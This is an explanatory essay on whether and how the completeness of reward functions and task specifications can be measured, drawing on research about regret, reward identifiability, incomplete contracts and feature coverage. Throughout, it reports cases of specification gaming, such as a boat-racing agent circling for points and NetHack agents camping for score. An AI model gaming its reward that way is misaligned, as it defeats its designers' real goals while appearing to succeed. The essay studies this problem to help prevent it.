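# Candidate metrics for how complete a reward or task specification is

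## What does it mean for a reward or task specification to be complete?

A specification is whatever a designer gives an AI system to optimise or satisfy, such as a reward function, a reward model learned from human judgements, a set of tests or a written task. It usually covers only part of what the designer wants. When a system scores well on the specification but fails the designer's actual aim, researchers call the result specification gaming, or reward hacking. Knowing beforehand how much of the aim a specification leaves out would help, and researchers have proposed several quantities that might measure this. Comparing them requires some agreement on what "complete" means, and the word has at least three senses.

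The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The reward was the in-game score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but no direct credit for getting round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it didn't finish the race.

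### States, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, describes such a problem with a few objects. A state s is a situation (where the boat and the targets are), an action a is something the agent can do in it, and transition probabilities determine the next state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, a = π(s) in the simplest case. A reward function attaches a number R(s, a, s′) to each step. The return of a run adds these numbers up, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

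G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy's return usually depends partly on chance, so its value is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over the runs it could produce. In a given environment, a reward function therefore ranks policies, with π₁ at least as good as π₂ when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define an objective as such a ranking in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

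Two reward functions matter for completeness. The specified reward, R_s, is the one the system actually receives; for the boat it was points for targets. The intended objective, R*, is the reward function that would rank outcomes as the author wants them ranked, assuming one exists. Writing J* for expected return under R*, the regret of a policy is the intended value lost by following it:

Regret(π) = max over π′ of J*(π′) − J*(π)

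If R* puts all its weight on finishing the race, the circling boat has the largest regret there is.

### Three senses of "complete"

In the weakest sense, a specification is complete if it is defined for every case. A reward function always meets this standard because it returns a number for every combination of state and action, including those its author never imagined. If the author forgets a consideration, the function still assigns it a value, often zero, and an optimiser treats that zero exactly as it would a deliberate one. Tests and written tasks, by contrast, can leave cases undefined, because a test suite exercises only the inputs it contains and an instruction may not cover the situation at hand.

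A specification is determinate if the policies that do best under it all behave alike in the states they reach. A specification can be defined everywhere without being determinate. *SpecRL* (2026), a preprint on training a model to write formal specifications of programs, addresses an extreme case, the annotation "ensures true". Every program satisfies it, so it passes verification without ruling anything out. The training scheme gives such annotations zero reward because otherwise a vacuous specification that passes verification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

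In the demanding sense, a specification is complete if it is faithful, meaning that a system that optimises it also does well under R*. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and regret is the natural measure of it, though measuring worst-case regret requires stating the range of policies, environments or objectives considered.

In a toy version of the boat race, a specification can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. Suppose the boat can finish by a north or south channel, or circle in the lagoon, and the author cares only about finishing. The numbers are expected returns.

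| Specification | North | South | Circle | Defined for every case | Determinate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R*, for comparison | 10 | 10 | 0 | | | |
| Every outcome scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Points for targets | 5 | 5 | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| One point for finishing | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Written order: "enter the lagoon and circle" | – | – | – | no | yes | no |

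Points for targets give a number in every case and single out one behaviour, but that behaviour has a regret of 10, the maximum. The written order specifies what the boat does on an ordinary day but not what it does if the lagoon is blocked, and its regret is also 10. The single point for finishing does not determine which channel the boat takes, but this adds no regret because R* assigns both channels the same value. So a specification can be faithful without being determinate. The reward for finishing would count as determinate if the two channels were treated as equivalent, but only someone who already knows R* can say that the choice between them does not matter.

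Some equivalences need no such knowledge. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward function as the form of a goal and the preference it induces over policies as its meaning, so two different-looking rewards can mean the same thing. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A less obvious example is potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each step, where φ is any function of the state. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a preprint, cites the 1999 result of Ng and colleagues that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The bonuses cancel along a run because the γφ(s′) added on arriving in a state offsets the φ(s) subtracted, one discount later, on leaving it. Over an endless run with bounded φ, only −φ(s₀) remains,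 so the return of every policy from the same start changes by the same amount.

Other forms of bonus have no such guarantee. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but does not penalise herself for getting slower. Her best plan is to get slower and then improve, over and over. Google DeepMind (2020) likewise interprets the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. If the points had been differences of a potential, with γ near 1, a boat that circled back to the same state would have gained almost nothing.

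Both equivalence and faithfulness depend on the environment. The preprint *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a policy's value as J(π) = η^π · R, where the vector η^π contains the discounted frequency of each transition under the policy. Changing the transition probabilities changes these frequencies, so two rewards that were equivalent may stop being so. In *AI Finds A Way*, a preprint that collects firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. A completeness score should therefore be defined for a reward function and an environment together.

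Designers also want a reward that agents can learn from, and they may choose a less faithful one to get it. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a testbed, the real goal is a rare event called Ascension. A program can detect Ascension easily, so rewarding only that would be faithful, but agents almost never reach it and so would learn nothing. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, although it is less faithful. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels killing monsters.

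### Four ways to fall short

Many analyses write the intended objective as a weighted sum of features, R* = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ, where each feature φᵢ is an aspect of the outcome the author cares about. (φᵢ is unrelated to the potential φ above.) In this model, a specified reward can go wrong in four ways. The names and traffic examples for all but omission come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studies how agents exploit nine deliberately flawed rewards.

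- Omission. The feature has no term at all. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room has no term for the vase in its path.
- Wrong weights, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. The author wants short commutes and little acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, and the reward includes both but counts acceleration too lightly.
- Wrong concept, their "ontological" misspecification. The reward captures congestion by average vehicle speed when the author cares about average commute time.
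- Too narrow a scope. A city monitors speed only on its highways, and congestion moves to local streets.

These categories overlap. Omitting a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so omission is an extreme case of misweighting. A narrow scope is also an omission, of places rather than features. A reward that uses speed in place of commute time could also be said to omit commute time. One of Pan and colleagues' pandemic-response rewards ignores political cost, which looks like an omission, but they classify it as ontological. Another of their ontological cases penalises shooting in an Atari game when the true objective has no such penalty. Because that reward has an extra term, a list of missing items would not reveal the problem.

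"Incomplete" could cover any way a reward departs from what the designer wants, or only omission. Ordinary usage favours the narrow reading, since a reward that mentions both commute time and acceleration but weights them poorly seems wrong rather than incomplete. The narrow reading is also practical, because a designer can check a list for missing items and add them. But it makes a poor metric for predicting harm. If the weight on acceleration is cut to a thousandth of its proper value, the reward still mentions every feature and gets a perfect score, yet an optimiser would treat it almost exactly like a reward that left acceleration out. For that purpose the wide reading seems better, with "omission" kept for the narrow one. The drawback is that completeness then means the same as faithfulness, and can no longer be measured by counting what has been left out.

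### The incomplete contract

The wide reading also has a precedent in contract theory. In economics, a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with those of the principal, the person who hires the agent. Nobody writes such contracts, and a law-and-economics reference entry on FindLaw describes the complete contingent contract as imaginary but useful as the end point of a spectrum.

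Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the idea of incomplete contracts to reward functions. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but it requires delivery even if a hurricane has wiped out the crop and payment even if the peas are rotten, which neither party intended. Legal writers distinguish contracts with gaps, where no term covers the situation, from contracts whose terms cover every situation but do not vary enough with circumstances. The pea contract has the second fault, which is the only one of the two that a reward function can have, because it is defined everywhere.

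The same distinction helps in reading *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the analogy to language models. The paper defines a complete contract as one that has a reward "optimally defined" for every pair of input and output. A learned reward model already returns a score for every pair, so completeness in this sense depends on whether those scores are optimal.

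Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare economists' reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for misspecified rewards. Neither contracting parties nor reward designers can think of every contingency. Drafting contracts and engineering rewards both take effort. Courts cannot verify some conditions, just as no known technique can train on some rewards. Parties sometimes leave terms open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party fill the gap, and designers may likewise plan to revise a reward. Strategic silence is common between humans but applies less to reward design, since a designer does not bargain with a machine over its reward. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should aim for the best incomplete reward they can write.

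Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, stronger incentives on the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, and may do better with a fixed salary. For rewards, this means that adding a correct and relevant term can make a specification less faithful. Any metric that rises with each added term will therefore sometimes rise when the specification has become less faithful.

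The analogy with contracts has limits, and economists themselves dispute why contracts are incomplete. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, argues that the parties' inability to foresee or describe what may happen does not explain incompleteness, provided they can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs. *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts* explains how the parties can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details after events have occurred, under rules that make honest reporting worthwhile. This solution probably helps reward designers less than it helps contracting parties. It assumes that each party can value an outcome when it occurs and that someone then completes the contract, whereas an agent in training acts on its reward long before anyone reviews the result.

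Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress a second limit. A human paid by the box walks round the vase, because courts and custom supply implied terms that the written contract lacks. The robot's reward has no such implied terms, so the same wording is less complete for the robot than for the person. Their claim that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms remains a conjecture. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a preprint that builds an optimisation method on the same principal-agent idea, describes their paper as mostly a conceptual framework. That seems fair, because their paper offers a way of thinking about incompleteness but no way to measure it.

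### What a reward function cannot express

Even an author with unlimited foresight and effort could not express every task with the kind of reward most reinforcement learning uses. These rewards, called Markov rewards, depend only on the latest step and not on the history before it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such rewards can express. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the start state than every unacceptable one. (Their stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie for best.) They proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no Markov reward does this.

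One of their examples requires the agent to take different actions in two states. The impossibility is easy to check if the two states simply alternate whatever the agent does. A policy's value is then one amount for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. Call the actions 1 and 2, and write V₁₂ for the value of choosing 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Then

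V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because both sides add up the same four amounts. The two acceptable policies stand on the left and the two unacceptable ones on the right, so the acceptable pair cannot both beat the unacceptable pair, whatever numbers the designer picks. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in a similar way when the state records only the agent's position. If the state also recorded the last move, a penalty for turning would express it.

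Tasks that no Markov reward can express also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a reward exists for a given task in a finite environment, and returns one if it does. However, the designer has to supply the list of acceptable policies, which is most of the difficulty for any realistic task. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. So if the designer does not know which environment the system will run in, there may be no Markov reward that completely specifies the task.

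A richer language can express more tasks, but its objectives may be harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, including temporal logic, which can say that something must eventually or always hold, and reward machines, which carry a limited memory of what has happened. They proved that five of the formalisms, including these two, can each express a task that the other four cannot. The formalisms at the top of their ordering can express everything that those below them can, but they suspect that none of these top formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. We should therefore specify whether "complete" means complete among the specifications that a given language allows or complete outright.

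The same line of work raises a doubt about whether R* exists. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) proved that a preference over histories fits a Markov reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard conditions of expected-utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over when the same step comes before two different histories. One of the standard four is also called completeness, and it requires that for any two prospects the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, as when someone is equally happy to get an apple or a banana. It differs from having no judgement about how two things compare, which some philosophers think is the case with justice and mercy. If a specification's author has no judgement about how two outcomes compare, no R* represents what the author wants, so R_s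 has nothing to be complete with respect to. Every metric that compares a specification with R* assumes that this does not happen. That assumption is harmless for a boat race but may not be for a written instruction to be both fair and kind.

### What a metric would be for

The requirements for a metric depend on its use. The least demanding use is comparing two candidate rewards for the same task to see which is more complete. This takes only an ordering, which need not rank every pair. Abel and Ho's view of meaning offers a starting point, since two rewards that rank policies identically in an environment should get the same score there, even if they are written differently. Counting the terms in a reward fails this test, because a shaping bonus can add terms without changing the ranking.

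Deciding when to stop specifying requires a metric that is in units of loss or can be converted into them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the choice between building a fuller reward now and deferring until more information arrives, and they frame it as a question about the size of the risk from releasing a system early. To answer it, a designer has to weigh the benefit of another week's work against its cost. A score of 80 percent does not help unless the designer knows how much loss the missing 20 percent could cause.

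Theorists would use a completeness metric in a third way, as a variable in formal models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, models gaming with tools from the theory of multi-task work and incomplete contracts. A model of that kind could naturally include a measure of how much of the objective the evaluation covers. The measure has to mean the same thing across tasks and be computable for real specifications. Otherwise the model can show that gaming grows as completeness falls, but not predict anything about a particular system.

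## Why can completeness not be measured without access to the intended objective?

A metric computed only from the specification and a model of the environment cannot measure faithfulness, because faithfulness also depends on the intended objective, R*. Such a metric would be the most convenient kind, since a designer can have both inputs before training starts, and it can still describe a specification in useful ways.

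### Two authors, one reward

Let m(R_s, E) be any metric whose only inputs are the specified reward R_s and the environment E. Suppose two designers write the same R_s for E, and let π_s be an optimal policy under R_s.

1. The first author wants exactly what R_s rewards, so R* = R_s. No policy does better than π_s under R*, and its regret is zero.
2. The second author wants the reverse, so R* = −R_s. Every policy's intended value is now the negative of its value under R_s. The policy with the highest specified value therefore has the lowest intended value, and its regret is the largest possible.
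3. The metric receives the same R_s and the same E in both cases, so it returns the same number.

The argument fails only where all policies score the same under R_s, because then neither author loses anything, whatever the system does. In all other cases, if regret is scaled from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the greatest loss the environment allows), any estimate of it from R_s and E alone is off by at least one half for one of the two authors. A metric that always returned one half would have a worst-case error no larger than that.

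Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a closely related result about agents. In their model, an agent sees an observed reward that may be a corrupted version of the true one, with both between 0 and 1. Every combination of a true reward R and a pattern of corruption has a counterpart with true reward 1 − R and a different corruption that produces the same observed reward. Over t steps, a policy's total true rewards in the two cases add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The larger of the policy's two regrets is at least their average, which is half the gap in total true reward between the best and worst policies. So every policy's worst-case regret, over all true rewards and corruptions, is at least half the maximum possible regret.

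In their example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell whether the shower reward or the cake reward is the faulty one. A metric computed only from R_s and E cannot distinguish them either.

### A prior is a form of access

Nobody who wants a boat to finish a race writes a reward for staying away from the finish, and a metric could include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over what R* might be. Suppose the prior gives probability p to R* = R_s and 1 − p to the reverse. The expected regret of π_s, on the rescaled measure, is then 1 − p, which depends only on the prior, not on the specification.

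With a richer prior, the specification matters again, but the score is still the completeness expected under that prior. Two analysts with different priors will give the same reward different scores, and only facts about what the reward's author wants could show which score is more accurate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a preprint, treats the true reward as too complex to write down exactly and explicitly models it as a random variable, so any expected loss in the model is an average over an assumed distribution of objectives.

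Priors can still be legitimate, and a good one could be based on records of how designers' past rewards went wrong. But compiling those records requires people who can say what the designers wanted, so the prior depends on someone having had access to the intended objective, R*.

Everitt and colleagues get information about the true reward from a different assumption. They suppose that the designers have made sure the reward is correct in certain "safe" states, such as when the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small amount, but all their own examples, including the boat race, violate that assumption. They also proved that even when corruption is limited, agents that reason from a prior and try to correct for the corruption can still suffer near-maximal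 regret.

### Evidence that fits many objectives

Designers often have some evidence about R*, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or judgements about which of two runs is better. A metric can take this evidence as a third input, but the argument then applies to any two objectives that fit the evidence equally well. Such pairs exist when the evidence is finite, because it contains no information about cases that nobody compared, and they can exist even when the evidence is unlimited.

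In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far different sources of evidence can narrow down the intended reward function, R*. They model a source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. A learner sees f(R*), so every reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R*) fits the data perfectly. If more than one fits, R* is only partially identifiable from that source. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies. The table lists four of the sources they analyse. The last column gives the implications for measuring regret, which follow from their results but are not part of them.

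| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves open | Regret in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect demonstrator that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Only whether it is zero |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions | Computable |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Computable |
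| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | All of that, the scale of the reward, and possibly more | Not computable in general |

A demonstrator who always steers the boat to the finish shows that circling is worse, but not how much worse. If finishing is worth 10, circling could be worth 9.99 or −1,000.

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that the noise in this model has a known shape, with the judge making more mistakes when two runs are close in value. The probability that the judge prefers run 2 to run 1 is

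P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs and β measures how reliable the judge is. Someone who knows β and sees each pair judged many times can therefore work back to the difference in return. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. From the order alone, no one can tell whether a certain second place is better than a coin toss between first and third, and a policy in an uncertain environment has to make choices of exactly that kind.

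Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose that during training an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state has the same average as a reward of 100 for A and −98 for B, so no demonstration in that environment distinguishes the two. If the action always leads to B after deployment, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −98. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for a wide class of evidence, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, if rewards can depend on the state the system arrives in.

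Their results concern idealised data, but language models are commonly trained against reward models learned from a finite set of human comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a preprint, describes such a reward as partially identified and limited by the comparisons the data cover. Experiments support this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. They diverged on unfamiliar data, and models that started from different pretraining runs agreed less than those that shared one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), also a preprint, trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same answers differed substantially, and by more than a constant offset, which would have been harmless because it doesn't change rankings.

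Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of this disagreement to the language model from which each reward model was trained. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and the Gemma-based models words about relationships, with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Where the preference data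 left the reward undetermined, the starting model seems to have determined it. The shared data doesn't show which of the two resulting rewards is closer to what the people who supplied the preferences wanted.

### Preferences and irrationality

The "computable" entries in the table depend on knowing how a person's preferences turn into behaviour, including the exact form of their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; NeurIPS 2018) consider the case without that knowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Even perfect observation reveals only the policy, π = p(R).

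If we assume nothing about how a person plans, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because their planner could output the observed policy π whatever reward it receives. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because a planner could also produce whatever they do there, regardless of the reward.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and show that this preference picks out the wrong pairs. Three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are close to the simplest possible:

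- The person wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and follows π mechanically.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever π does.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π does, and always picks the worst available action.

A short program can build each of the three from π, so none needs a description much longer than that of π. Reversing a pair also adds little length. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite preferences and the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it is given. The two-author argument therefore applies even when the evidence is a complete record of someone's behaviour.

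These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward, have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. As evidence, they cite the numerical detail in human biases, the way judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of survey questions, and the long failure to find a simple theory of human preferences. These arguments are fairly weak. They suggest that the reasonable pair is complex, but any account of human behaviour is complicated, and the conjecture requires the reasonable pair to be more complex than its simplest rival. Much the same arguments would imply that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions.

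The problem for measuring completeness doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, it would be simpler than its reversal by only a small fixed margin, and further observation would not widen that margin because the two predict identical behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't be derived from behaviour alone, so they amount to a prior about people.

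Mistakes in such assumptions can be hard to notice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a workshop paper, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. They then simulated a person in a grid who considers only routes that end at a goal square, all of which cross lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It inferred a badly wrong reward and did much worse than it would have with the right assumption. In their randomised experiments the median regret from such mistakes was zero, so most did no harm, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. The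 error is easy to detect only when the person chooses something the robot had assumed was impossible.

### If you had R*, would you need a metric?

One could object that this makes the project circular, because anyone with the access to R* needed to measure completeness could train the system on R* directly and would not need the measurement.

One answer is that access to the intended objective can be partial. Anyone who watches the boat circle in the lagoon can see that something has gone wrong, even if they can't write a formula for good racing. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about irrationality: people often recognise it easily and agree about it, but find it very hard to define in a program. A measurement can rely on judgments of particular cases, although training on R* requires the formula itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a preprint, gives this as a main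 reason why developers judge reward models by how often they agree with human rankings.

However, a few verdicts alone can show that a specification is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Regret compares a policy with the best alternative, so if a judge finds an alternative that is better than π_s by d, the regret is at least d. Further verdicts can raise this lower bound, but they cannot show that the regret is small unless something else rules out the alternatives that nobody has judged.

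The objection also fails in constructed test environments, where the experimenter writes R* and hides it from the system. Freedman and colleagues could report regret because their human was simulated. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a preprint, an agent builds its own reward for a task, and the researchers check whether that reward ranks the agent's products in the same order as a benchmark grader hidden from the agent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), another preprint, compares a learned reward with a known one by how similarly they rank runs. Finding the optimal policies for the learned reward and measuring their value under the known one would have been closer to regret, but the researchers decided against it because training any policy was resource-intensive in their environments and finding an optimal one was intractable. Regret can therefore be impractical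 to compute even when R* is fully known.

Results from test environments are mostly evidence about methods for producing specifications. Recovering hidden objectives well on a hundred constructed tasks is a reason to trust a method on the next task only if designers in the field leave out the same sorts of things as the people who built the tests. The hidden grader is also R* only by stipulation, since a benchmark's author can misstate what they want.

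### Is there one intended objective?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that R* exists and is merely hard to access. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, question whether there is a single "true" reward. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human supervisor is mistaken about which is which. Rewards in their model attach to actions, and the robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so a reward can only favour one switch or the other. A reward that makes sense to the supervisor therefore favours the unsafe switch, and no reward is right in both the supervisor's model of the task and the robot's.

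The example also shows how a reversed objective can arise innocently. A sensible supervisor wants something ordinary, but the policy that scores highest under their reward is the worst one available.

The result depends partly on what the reward function takes as input. A reward of the form R(s, a, s′) would let the designer reward arrival in the safe state, and the same function would then work in both models. This fix may not always be possible, since Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no single reward that works across several environments.

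Mechergui and Sreedharan use expectations instead of a true reward. An expectation limits how often a policy visits a set of states, for example by requiring that it never reach the unsafe end state. A reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot's environment violates an expectation. Expectations carry over from the supervisor's model to the robot's even when the reward does not.

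This seems to narrow the idea of R* rather than abolish it, because the supervisor clearly ranks the two end states and is wrong only about which switch leads to which. But it affects how to measure completeness. Asking a supervisor whether the reward looks right tests it against their beliefs about the environment, and this supervisor would approve the reward that sends the robot to the unsafe state. Asking which outcomes the supervisor wants avoids the problem.

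### What a designer can check without R*

Several properties of a specification can be checked from the specification and the environment alone.

- Undefined cases. A designer can list the possible inputs or states and look for any that no test or clause covers. Reward functions always pass.
- Contradictions. A robot told to keep the door shut at all times and to open it for deliveries cannot obey both when a van arrives. If the clauses take the form of limits on how often a policy visits various states, linear programming can determine whether any policy satisfies them all. A reward function cannot contradict itself because it adds its terms up, which turns any conflict into a trade-off set by the weights.
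- Clauses that never apply. A reward for a transition that the system cannot reach from its starting states changes no policy's value, as Skalse and colleagues note. A search through the reachable states will find such terms, although a term that is idle in one environment may matter in another.
- Determinacy. One of Mechergui and Sreedharan's linear programs looks for an optimal policy that visits a given state, and another looks for one that avoids it. If both exist, the specification leaves open whether the system goes there.

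None of these checks uses R*, so the two-author argument applies to all of them, and each gives the same result whether regret is zero or maximal. In the toy boat race, the reward that gives points for targets passes every check but leads to maximum regret, while the reward that gives a single point for finishing fails the determinacy check but leads to no regret.

The checks are more useful as a source of questions for the author, which is how Mechergui and Sreedharan use theirs. The supervisor may want the robot to avoid some of the states that no optimal policy visits in the supervisor's model, and may require it to reach some of the states that every optimal policy visits. Only the supervisor can say which. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, their method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions per problem, depending on the task and grid size. The answers came from the experimenters'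 own record of which states mattered.

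## Does counting the relevant features a specification names measure its completeness?

The simplest completeness metric is feature coverage, J/L, where L is the number of features that the intended objective R* depends on and J is the number of those features that the specification names. If a delivery robot's designer cares about speed, package condition, noise and pedestrian safety, but the reward scores only speed and package condition, its coverage is 2/4. Computing coverage requires less knowledge of R* than computing regret does, because the designer has to know which features matter but not how much. Coverage predicts loss quite well in some models, but those models treat all features alike and limit the harm that neglecting one of them can do.

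### What happens to an omitted feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy utility depends on only J of the L features that determine the intended utility U, with J < L. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each feature, and U rises with every one of them. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every feature. The model's only assumption about the robot's behavior is that it moves the world through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

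Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers proxies that rise with each named feature. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. If one stayed above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a named feature. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. This isn't necessarily a disaster, they note, because the lower bound may be harmless.

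Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to any level u or below, however bad u is. The first is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

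1. Because the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, it contains a state where the proxy is as high as it gets within the set.
2. From that state the robot can lower the omitted feature a little further and raise a named one. The proxy can therefore go higher than it does anywhere in the set.
3. The robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, so it eventually leaves the set, and utility is then below u.

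The compactness condition excludes cases where the robot can trade features at a constant rate. If U = s₁ + s₂ and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, the robot can take from s₂ and add to s₁ forever while utility stays at 10. Unlimited harm requires the rate of exchange to get worse as the trade continues, either because each gain in one feature adds less utility or because it requires a larger loss in the other.

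The proof holds however many features the proxy omits, as long as it omits at least one. A specification that names 99 percent of the features can even lead to a slightly worse outcome than one that names 1 percent. Suppose there are 100 features, U is their sum, and a state is feasible when e^s₁ + … + e^s₁₀₀ ≤ 100. The best state has every feature at 0, for a utility of 0. If a specification names 99 features, it can raise their total by only about 1, so if the omitted feature can fall to −1,000, the final utility is about −999. If a specification names one feature and the other 99 cannot fall below −10, the final utility is about −985.

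This comparison gives the two specifications different lower bounds. If every bound were −10, the fuller specification would end at about −9, much higher than the other. But a designer who has overlooked a feature is unlikely to know how far it can fall, and the fraction J/L doesn't measure this. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, any coverage below 100 percent is compatible with any amount of loss.

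### A recommender system where the count works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is much milder. A content recommender affects four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they reward those two. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls.

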